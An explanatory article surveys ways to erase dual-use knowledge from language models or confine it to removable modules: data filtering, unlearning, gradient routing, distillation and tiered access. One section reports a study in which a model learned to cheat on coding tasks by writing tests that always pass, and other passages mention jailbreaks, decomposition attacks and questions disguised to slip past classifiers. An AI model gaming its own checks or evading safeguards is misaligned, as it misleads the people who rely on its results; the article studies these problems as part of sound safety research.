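# Erasing an unwanted AI capability or keeping it in a removable module

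## What it means to erase a capability or to keep it in a removable part

Large language models get most of their abilities from text that developers collect from the internet, and some of those abilities are unwelcome. A model trained on the virology literature can help a researcher design a vaccine or help someone make a pathogen. Knowledge with both kinds of use is called dual-use knowledge. Developers mostly deal with it by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by screening what users type and what models answer, but these measures leave the knowledge inside the model. A smaller body of research tries either to erase the knowledge or to gather it, during training, into a module, which is a marked set of parameters that the developer can switch off, delete, or remove and store securely. The choice between the two approaches depends partly on how networks learn and partly on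 whether anyone should still have the knowledge afterwards.

### How a model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a parameter or weight, and a large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training algorithm adjusts the parameters when the model makes mistakes. A mistake here means giving a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in a text, and the size of the mistake is called the loss. For every parameter, the algorithm calculates which way and how steeply the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Together, these values are called the gradient. The algorithm then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the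 next batch of text.

By default, every training text can change every parameter in the model. Facts about viruses therefore end up spread across the same weights that store chemistry and English grammar, which is mostly why they are hard to remove.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model is trained on an enormous and varied collection of text for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning is another kind of later training, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. When a developer releases an "open-weight" model, the public can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them.

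To remove one capability and keep the rest, a developer needs forget data, which are examples of what the model should lose, and retain data, which are examples of what it should keep. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on English Wikipedia and used the biology articles, 3.7% of the text, as forget data. The two kinds of data never separate cleanly, since an article on medicine or the environment may teach a good deal of biology. Their method therefore allows for a third set of text whose label is uncertain.

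### Capabilities and behaviours

A capability, such as expert knowledge of virology, is something a model is able to do, whereas a behaviour, such as cheating on tests, is something it tends to do, whether or not it could do otherwise.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied a clear case of keeping an unwanted capability in a removable part. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write short programs that combine some integers to reach a target. The model also wrote the test that checked each program, and it earned full reward whenever the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to cheat on most attempts by writing a test that always passes. The researchers then repeated the training with two removable sets of added parameters, and attempts that a monitor flagged as cheating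 could change only one set. Removing that set reduced cheating to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

The model had lost the tendency to write fake tests, or the remaining weights had never acquired it. Nothing in this result suggests that the model had lost the ability, and it would presumably still write a fake test for a user who asked.

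Whether to keep a copy of a removed module depends partly on who would use it. A vaccine laboratory could use a virology module. It is hard to think of anyone who would need a cheating module for their work, so the reason to keep one would more likely be to study it.

### Five arrangements

Suppose a developer is about to train a model on text that includes expert virology papers, some of them on how to reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence.

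The developer can use data filtering, which leaves those papers out of the training data so that the model never learns what is in them. But the papers are hard to separate from harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also points out that filtering produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, so a developer who also wants a version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory has to train a second model.

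Or the developer can train on everything and overwrite the virology afterwards. This is unlearning, and the method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed shows how it works. They compared the network's internal activity when a prompt described it as a novice at some hazardous subject with its activity when the prompt described it as an expert. The difference gives a direction, from expert towards novice. They then fine-tuned the model on a loss with two parts:

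total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss pushes the network's activity on forget data along the novice direction. The retain loss penalises changes to its activity on ordinary text, and α sets the balance between the two. A closely related method, RMU, pushes towards a random direction instead and has become the usual baseline for later work. The overwriting preserved general biology but removed much introductory virology along with the hazardous material.

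A third possibility is to confine the virology to a module while the model learns it, and then delete the module. The usual tool is gradient routing, which lets chosen data update only chosen parameters (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, *Gradient Routing*, 2024). The whole network helps to predict the words of a virology paper, but the resulting updates go wholly or mainly to the virology module. Afterwards the developer sets the module's parameters to zero (ablation) or removes them from the network (excision). The remaining parameters are called the shared weights.

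The developer can also follow the same steps up to the last one, then store the module instead of deleting it. The public model (the network without its module) can be identical, number for number, to the one the developer would have released after deletion, but the developer still has a file from which it can rebuild the full model for approved users. With four modules, each on or off, Anthropic could configure one trained model in 16 ways, though it has not applied the method to any of its production models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) make storage part of the procedure. They cut out the hazardous parts, clean up the remainder, put the parts back for further training, and cut them out again before release.

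Finally, the developer can leave the virology in the shared weights and tie its use to a special token. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put such a token in front of hazardous sentences during training, then taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them when it is absent. Only the company running the model can insert the real token. This assumes that the company never hands over the weights, and Lee and colleagues do not consider attackers who have them.

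### The copy from before the removal

Developers routinely save checkpoints, complete snapshots of a model's weights at some moment in training, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A developer who overwrites a model's knowledge of virology therefore very likely still has an earlier copy of the model that contains it, and this copy is easy to overlook.

A company may keep the original model on purpose. Li and colleagues suggested that a company could serve the unlearned model to everyday users and the original to approved ones, such as virology researchers and security professionals. The company would then still store the original, which is in one respect easier to misuse than a detached module because it is a whole working model. Shilov and colleagues likewise note that their training run produces two models, one from before ablation and one from after. When researchers start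 from public weights, as Jin and colleagues did with versions of Qwen and Gemma, the original stays available to everyone. This is no objection to their experiment, but it means the capability is removed only from the edited version.

When a developer describes a capability as erased, it may be gone only from the delivered model or also from the developer's storage, depending on the arrangement. In the table, "leakage" means the part of the unwanted learning that ends up in the shared weights.

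| Arrangement | Virology in the delivered weights | What the developer must destroy to have no copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never learned | Only what the filter missed | No weights, though the filtered-out papers remain |
| Overwritten in place | Possibly a good deal, in suppressed form | Every checkpoint from before the overwriting |
| Confined to a module, then deleted | Leakage | Every checkpoint that includes the module |
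| Confined to a module, then stored | Leakage | The module, and every checkpoint that includes it |
| Left in the shared weights behind a marker | All of it | The model itself |

The risk that archived checkpoints add is a separate matter, but a comparison between "deleting" and "storing" that ignores them will flatter deletion.

### Where separable parts come from

Networks with separable parts are older than language models, and researchers first built them for reasons unrelated to safety. Jacobs and colleagues described mixtures of experts in 1991, and Shazeer and colleagues gave the idea its modern large-scale form in 2017. In a current mixture of experts, each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts. A router, a learned part of the network, scores the experts for every token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score.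 The design is attractive because the model can have a great many parameters while using only a fraction of them on any one token.

When the experts in such a model specialise on their own, they do not reliably divide the work by subject, according to earlier studies cited in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). There may therefore be no single virology expert to remove.

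Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, avoided this by dropping the learned router during training and assigning experts by label. They had eight sources of text, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, and gave each source its own expert in every layer. They could then switch off one expert and compare the result with a model that had never trained on that source. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Averaged over the eight sources, perplexity was 18.2 with the matching expert in place, 28.5 with it switched off, and 30.6 for a model trained without that source. Switching off the expert therefore produced a little over four-fifths of the increase in perplexity that came from leaving the source out of training. They cautioned that this doesn't guarantee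 the model has fully forgotten anything, because the attention layers and input embeddings were also trained on all the sources.

Adapters were originally developed to customise a large model with little computation. The developer freezes the trained network and trains a small addition to it. LoRA, the common kind of adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 trains only about 131,000. Since the original weights never change, removing the adapter restores the earlier model exactly. Shilov and colleagues compare their gradient masking to adapters, in that the whole network takes part in the prediction but only a designated part learns from it.

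The virology module in the running example draws on both lines of work. Roland and colleagues keep a large core that is always active and attach small modules to it, one per subject. In DEMix, each expert had to learn basic language structure from its own source, which works badly when a subject makes up a very small share of the training text, as virology does.

### Reading the two measures

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. To avoid publishing the most dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues had experts write questions about its precursors, neighbours and components instead. The small open model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on the biology questions before unlearning and 29.3% after. On the crude assumption that a model either knows an answer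 or guesses at random, Zephyr-7B knew about 54% of the answers before and about 6% after.

A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score does not establish that the model is dangerous, since building a weapon also takes the ability to put the pieces together in order. Ignorance alone does not produce scores well below 25%. The marked model of Lee and colleagues scored 17.9% on biology, and a model they had trained only to refuse scored 1.9%, because these models were declining to answer and the test counts that as wrong.

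The compute ratio, which Roland and colleagues introduced, measures how well a model predicts text on a subject, and states the result as an amount of training. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on, say, virology papers about a hundred times along the way. They fit a smooth curve to these points. Then they take the model under test, measure its loss on the same papers, and read off the curve the step at which the ordinary model had that loss. In symbols, if L(s) is the ordinary model's loss after s steps,

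compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

If the ordinary run lasts 10,000 steps and the tested model does as well on virology as the ordinary one did at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. The ratio can exceed 1, which means the tested model does better on virology than the finished ordinary model.

In one experiment, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data. On the subjects the models were supposed to lack, filtering left a ratio of 0.85, because the unlabelled papers stayed in the training data and the model learned from them. Their modules left a ratio of 0.60.

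That result is better than it may sound, because loss falls more and more slowly as training goes on, so a large difference in training can be a small difference in loss. If loss fell with the tenth root of the number of steps, a model with a compute ratio of 0.6 would have a loss only about 5% above the finished model's. A ratio of zero is also not a realistic target. In a test on children's stories, a model trained on no stories from the category about deadlines still reached 0.65 on them, presumably because predicting such a story mostly takes ordinary English. A compute ratio should therefore be compared with that of a filtered model of the same size. The size matters because the filtered model's ratio falls as models grow and more of the ordinary model's progress comes from the subject itself.

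## The case for erasing the capability and keeping no copy

A developer who stores a virology module has to protect it for as long as the knowledge in it stays dangerous. During that time, an employee could leak the file, or a thief could copy it and put it back into the public model. A court could order the developer to hand it over. Another company could buy the developer and switch the module on. Someone also has to guard the keys and keep track of who may use them. A developer who keeps no copy has none of these problems. This argument holds even if each event is unlikely, because a developer who keeps the module has to avoid all of them indefinitely.

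Deletion also makes it simpler to argue that a model is safe. Developers increasingly write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. A safety case can be mostly about the model if the model cannot do the dangerous thing, but it also has to cover locks, passwords and staff if the capability is kept in storage. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's resistance to tampering is good evidence for a safety case.

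In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that how thorough the removal must be depends on the threat. For copyrighted text, it is usually enough that the model stops printing it. For hazardous knowledge, they argue that attackers will look for whatever is left, so only "true forgetting" will do, meaning that the model is equivalent to one retrained without the data. "A model that cannot forget is a model that cannot be secured," they write. That claim seems too strong for a company that keeps its weights secret and can monitor how people use the model, but it is about right for weights that anyone can download.

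### Leaving the text out of training

Data filtering appeals to someone who wants no copy of the capability to exist, because it leaves no old checkpoints to find and destroy.

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, built a filter with two stages. They first had a language model read 15,231 papers on hazardous biology and list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then pruned the list to 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data, so about 92% of documents need only a text search. In the second stage, a small neural network estimates how likely each of the other documents is to be hazardous, and the filter removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

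They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document the word list flagged. For a third, they used the word list alone on the first 500 billion tokens and both filtering stages on the last 50 billion, which contained more science.

| Training data | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
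| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Second stage added late in training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing scores 25% on all three tests. The multiple-choice column leaves out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the next column's test, the model is never shown the options together, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models score close to 25% on that test. On multiple choice, they keep at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, presumably because some wrong options are easy to rule out without knowing much virology.

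Filtering also removes harmless text. The classifier that Shilov and colleagues cite, which caught 98% of the hazardous documents, was this word list without the second stage. Its precision on a test set was 44%, meaning that more than half of the documents it caught were harmless.

The 44% figure is probably too high for web data, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web. In another run, O'Brien and colleagues removed only the documents that the second stage rated more likely hazardous than not. These made up 0.94% of the pretraining data, against 8.4% for the word list. If those ratings are roughly right, around nine in ten of the documents that the word list removed were harmless. Terms on the list such as "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly" suggest what kinds of harmless documents were lost. That loss was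 a bigger drawback than the extra computation, which was under 1% of the amount used for training.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of spotting harmful documents. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of written rules worked best on their test set, but running a model of that size over a whole training corpus would have cost too much. They instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, that did almost as well. They then trained pairs of models on the same number of examples, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

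Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. That removes a third of the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. This is fairly weak evidence either way, because the unfiltered model was not far above chance. When Chen and colleagues added the larger model as a second check, filtering no longer reduced hazardous knowledge. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the AI-written ones in their test set.

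These filters are all crude because they remove whole documents. OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from an English training set because a few of the documents quoted French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, a placeholder replaced them, and the model got no training signal from those positions.

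They measured the effect with a measure similar to the compute ratio, read from a trend line through unfiltered models of different sizes. For their largest model, it was about a thirtieth with document filtering and less than a 7,000th with token removal. The second figure is a rough estimate. Their smallest model used something like a 900th of the largest one's compute, so they must have extended the trend line well below anything they trained. But the filtered models also scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, and their performance in biology fell only slightly.

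Rathi and Radford tested whether a model must understand a danger in order to refuse to help with it, as some researchers have worried. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer other ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. It seems easy for a model to detect that a subject is unfamiliar. However, the document-filtered model refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones.

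It is hard to tell how much companies filter their training data. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the large companies "are incredibly secretive" about such practices, though OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for its 2025 open-weight model.

### Overwriting the knowledge in a trained model

Filtering is no help to a developer who has already trained the model. RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activity on forget data in a random direction, is much cheaper than starting again. Each layer of a network turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer reads. RMU fine-tunes some of the layers to minimise this loss:

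loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the activations at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀ is the activations at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is the fixed random direction, and c scales it. The first term is smallest when every token of a virology paper produces the same meaningless activations, c·u, which give the later layers no useful information. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Another method, MaxEnt, works on the outputs instead. It trains the model to give every possible next token equal probability on forget data, while training it normally on retain data.

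The RMU loss does not measure whether the facts have left the weights. A network could satisfy the first term by learning to recognise virology and scrambling its activations from that point on, while the facts remain stored in later layers. This is probably part of why a little further training brings the knowledge back. Shankar and colleagues reviewed the literature up to mid-2026 and concluded that no method family they covered produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the data.

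Overwriting can also damage harmless knowledge nearby. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used 100 safe biology questions, generated by GPT-5.2, on subjects close to the hazardous ones. After RMU, accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to 26% for Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 47% for Zephyr-7B. The Llama result may partly reflect a poorly chosen setting, because that model's general knowledge score also dropped from 60% to 40%. The Zephyr result is more worrying because its general knowledge score fell by only about one point, so the usual test would have missed the damage. No human expert checked the biology questions, but flaws in them are unlikely to explain such large drops.

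So a developer who wants no copy to exist can't stop here, since the unlearned model itself is still something of a copy.

### Copying only the outputs into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a way to make unlearning go deeper. (This is not the Lee who proposed marker tokens.) Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. At each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token w, and training shrinks the gap between these probabilities and the student's:

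gap = Σ p_teacher(w) · log( p_teacher(w) / p_student(w) )

The gap is zero when the two models agree exactly. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities and never from its weights.

In their main experiment, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a twin, which they called the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. The bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean, but when they fine-tuned it on Korean text, it recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. They also trained another model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

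Very different weights can produce the same outputs. When the bilingual model copies the oracle, training only has to stop the model's internal mechanisms for Korean from affecting its output. The two models' outputs then nearly match, and nothing in training pushes the bilingual model to remove those mechanisms. The fresh student never had them, and the oracle's outputs contain almost no information from which it could learn them.

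A developer normally has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. In an arithmetic experiment, the unlearning method MaxEnt cut a model's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while its accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. Distilling that model into a new network made the removal much harder to reverse. A model unlearned with RMU was a worse teacher because it scored only 62% on addition and subtraction and still scored nearly 7% on multiplication and division.

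Training a fresh student costs about as much as training the original model. To save some of this, the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation:

student's starting weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × s × random noise

With m at 0 nothing changes, and with m and s both at 1 the student starts from scratch. At the strongest setting tested, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method took 60–80% of the compute of retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

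That compute comes on top of the original training run, so a developer who knows in advance what to remove would do better to filter the training data. The method makes more sense when the developer discovers the problem late, or was going to distil the model anyway to make it cheaper to run. Afterwards, the developer would still have to destroy both the original model and the unlearned teacher.

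The evidence from a realistic model is much weaker. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, at m = 0.25, the method slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge but cut the general knowledge score from 55% to 49%, and the overall trade-off was no better than with other methods. At m = 0.6, the value used in some of the small experiments, general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to a lack of compute, which is plausible because they repaired Gemma with only 300 million tokens. The language experiment at m = 0.6 needed about 35% of the original training data, which for Gemma would be some 700 billion tokens.

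### When the law requires deletion

Sometimes the law requires a developer to erase. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand, in certain circumstances, that a company erase their personal data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum, which it had accused of misleading customers about face recognition, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with their pictures. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, accepted that a regulator can order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data.

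Switching off a module but keeping it would probably not satisfy a duty to erase. The GDPR counts storage as a form of processing, and Article 18 gives people a separate right to have their data kept but not used. Locking a module away seems to fit Article 18 better than it fits erasure. But the regulation doesn't mention model weights, and a company could argue that nobody can recover personal data from its module, so this interpretation isn't settled law. The Everalbum order covered anything developed "in whole or in part" with the customers' data. Under that wording, even destroying a module might not be enough if the rest of the network had trained alongside it.

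In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) built a model in which disabling knowledge is very different from destroying it. They trained it on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each article used its own random set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, plus 500 neurons shared by all articles. To unlearn an article, the operator stops using its set. Facts found only in that article then mostly disappear, while facts that appear in several articles survive, much as if the researchers had retrained the model without that article.

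But the weights have not changed, and the software works out each article's set of neurons from its title, so anyone with the weights, the software and the title can bring the article back. Ghosal and colleagues note that the operator could permanently set those neurons to zero. However, each neuron in the pool serves around 75,000 articles, and about 55 such deletions would zero half the pool.

These rules depend on whose data a company used and how it got the data. They don't address pathogens, so they would not generally require a developer to destroy a virology module built from lawfully obtained papers.

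### What erasure costs, and what it leaves in the world

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each set of capabilities needs a separate training run. Someone who favours deletion can reply that they want only one model, and that the versions with the dangerous knowledge are the problem. Anthropic's objection matters only if some people ought to have that knowledge.

A company may still be able to serve trusted users without a second training run. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving those users a guarded database of dual-use documents for the model to consult. In their tests, filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. But finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than planning an experiment, so it is unclear how useful the database would be to a working laboratory. The company would also have to guard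 the database, so it would lose one advantage of keeping no copy.

Attackers can also put papers in a prompt, and those papers remain available after a model is filtered. O'Brien argues on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and that even aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". Still, an attacker has to know which papers matter and be able to get them. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP questions and datasets, and O'Brien and colleagues think assembling good material for retraining a filtered model could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert time.

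Filtering can also help an attacker, because the removed documents, gathered in one place, are ready-made material for teaching the subject. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release the documents they had filtered out. A developer who takes deletion seriously should probably not keep such a collection.

The objection that deletion also hurts defenders is harder to answer. Better filters would spare more of the neighbouring biology, but a vaccine laboratory may need the virology itself. Someone who favours deletion has to argue that the world is safer when neither attackers nor defenders get the model's help. This is plausible for pathogens, because the model could teach a novice more than an expert, who already knows much of what it could explain. It is much less plausible for cybersecurity, where defenders need the same knowledge to find flaws before attackers do, and attackers can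 use another company's model.

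## The case for storing dangerous knowledge in a module for trusted users

People who favour storage argue that defenders need dangerous knowledge too. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, asks whether a model should answer a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but so does someone trying to alter a virus to evade antibodies, and the wording of the question doesn't show which of them is asking. Erasing the knowledge leaves the vaccine designer without help, while keeping it available to everyone also helps the attacker. On this view, the developer should keep the knowledge and decide which users can access each subject.

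Computer security has an old rule called least privilege, which gives each user only the permissions their work requires. Roland and colleagues apply it to language models. A virologist the company has vetted would get access to the model's knowledge of virology, but not to its knowledge of nuclear physics or of how to break into networks.

### Matching knowledge to users

Wybitul proposes that developers sort sensitive knowledge by subject and risk, and decide what proof a user must show to access each category. In his biology example, anyone can access basic facts, but users need an identity check for protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR and a biosafety certificate for details of viral surface proteins. An identity check costs under $2 per user.

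The scheme covers fairly ordinary questions because an attacker can split a request that any model would refuse into a series of innocent-looking ones, which is called a decomposition attack. A safeguard based only on the text must either allow those questions from everyone or block them even for legitimate virologists.

Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That is reassuring for the company, but the people affected are often the ones the scheme is supposed to help, and some of them work in countries that don't issue the right certificates. Wybitul suggests manual approval for such cases and acknowledges that tying real names to questions creates a surveillance risk.

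A developer could also restrict dangerous knowledge to trusted users with a classifier, a second model that reads the answers and checks the user's permissions whenever a restricted subject comes up. But a classifier has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model it monitors, and an attacker can disguise a question so that the classifier misses it but the main model still answers it. If the virology knowledge is in a module, the model can't use it to answer a disguised question unless the module is active. This seems to me the best argument for modules over classifiers, though Wybitul described his own version of the idea as "entirely theoretical".

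### Tiered access in 2026

AI companies already vet users who want access to restricted capabilities. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access that give security professionals the company's most capable models with fewer automatic blocks. An earlier programme, Project Glasswing, gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws.

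OpenAI has similar programmes. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a pilot for cyber defenders in February 2026. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations the company's mainline models and refers those doing frontier research to a separate, more capable model, GPT-Rosalind. In May 2026 the company widened access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

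Sometimes the restriction covers a whole new model. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes two cases from June. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. Two weeks after effectively banning Mythos 5, the administration let Anthropic give it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

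Roland and colleagues object that tiered access is coarse, because a user gets either every capability of the strong model or a model that is weaker at everything. This describes the June restrictions well. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 Sol to do its accounts had to wait because of the harm the model could do to computer networks. The objection applies less to a programme that relaxes the safeguards on one subject. A security firm in Anthropic's programme presumably still meets the usual blocks on virology, so AI companies can already set access by subject to some extent.

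A module would mainly change the model the public gets, and a vetted laboratory might notice no difference. When access depends on safeguards, the public uses the same weights as the laboratory, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) can reach the knowledge. The safeguards also have to be broad. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that they "can create high friction for some researchers". If the public model lacked expert virology, OpenAI could probably loosen its filters and refuse fewer harmless questions.

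### Gradient routing

To build such a module, a developer has to control where the network learns each subject. Training normally works backwards from the loss. If v is the output of one unit in the network, and the units u take v as an input, the algorithm calculates how the loss L depends on v from how it depends on each u:

∂L/∂v = Σ ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

In gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues add a weight α to each connection:

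routed ∂L/∂v = Σ α · routed ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

The developer chooses each α separately for each piece of training data. If every α is 1, training works as usual. An α of 0 blocks the learning signal along its connection, but the connection still carries numbers forward when the model makes a prediction. In practice, Cloud and colleagues put masks on the outputs of a few layers, and most of the masks contained only zeros and ones.

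Their procedure for removing knowledge has three steps, which they call expand, route and ablate. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, aiming to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. First they added new neurons to certain layers. Then they trained the model from scratch. On selected words in the tree stories, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons did most of the learning. Finally they deleted the new neurons and trained the model very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

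The repair matters because deleting the module can also damage the model's general abilities. In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons broke the model, raising its loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. They then trained it for 32 steps on web text, and for a few more on two biology papers to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text.

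The method separated virology from the rest of the network, but the network still relied on the module. This complicates switching the module on and off, because repairing the network after removal changes the shared weights, and the stored module was trained to work with the old ones.

### Masking parameters instead of activations

Shilov and colleagues changed what the mask applies to, in a method they call selective gradient masking, or SGTM. Their module consists of some attention heads, which move information between tokens, and some hidden units in the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

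| Training text | When predicting | Module learns? | Shared weights learn? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as forget data | Whole network active | Yes | No |
| Label uncertain | Whole network active | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as retain data | Module set to zero | No | Yes |

The last row addresses the problem of the broken model. During training, the shared weights regularly predict ordinary text without the module, so they learn to work without it.

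The first row differs from the earlier method in a way that is easiest to see inside one MLP. The MLP takes an input x, computes hidden activations h = f(W₁x), where f is a simple nonlinear function, and outputs y = W₂h. Ordinary training calculates these gradients, among others:

∂L/∂W₂ = (∂L/∂y) · hᵀ

∂L/∂h = W₂ᵀ · (∂L/∂y)

Backpropagation then uses ∂L/∂h to calculate the gradient for W₁ and part of the gradient for all earlier layers. If the text is about virology, Cloud and colleagues would set the entries of ∂L/∂h for shared units to zero. This stops those units' part of W₁ from learning, but W₂ still learns, because its gradient doesn't depend on ∂L/∂h. The earlier layers also receive an incomplete gradient, which distorts the updates to the parts of the module in those layers.

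Shilov and colleagues instead calculate every gradient in full, then discard the ones for shared parameters. The module therefore has the same gradient as in ordinary training, and the virology paper doesn't change W₂'s shared part.

On Wikipedia, the model did much better with parameter masks than with activation masks. With activation masks, its losses at the end of training were about the same as a filtered model's a fifth of the way through. With parameter masks, it did as well on general topics as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. The penalty rose to 38% in medicine, chemistry and the environment, which are close to biology. In those subjects, the penalty was 7% for a filter that removed only the biology articles and 67% for one that removed the neighbouring subjects too.

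For storage, though, the model also has to be good at biology while the module is in place, and the model trained with the standard version of SGTM wasn't. Before ablation, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, so a trusted laboratory would have received a model that knew little biology. This is probably because only the module could learn from articles labelled as biology, and it had just 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads.

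Shilov and colleagues then tried a looser version, with 256 hidden units in the module and with biology articles also allowed to update some of the shared parameters. The penalty on biology before ablation fell from 85% to 30%. After ablation it was 88%, compared with 95% for the filter that removed only biology articles. A developer who plans to delete the module can therefore isolate it as strictly as possible, but one who plans to give a laboratory access to it has to accept somewhat less complete removal from the public model.

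### GRAM

Roland and colleagues designed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, for access control from the start. They leave the attention heads alone and place one small module per subject beside the MLP in every layer. The combined output is a sum:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

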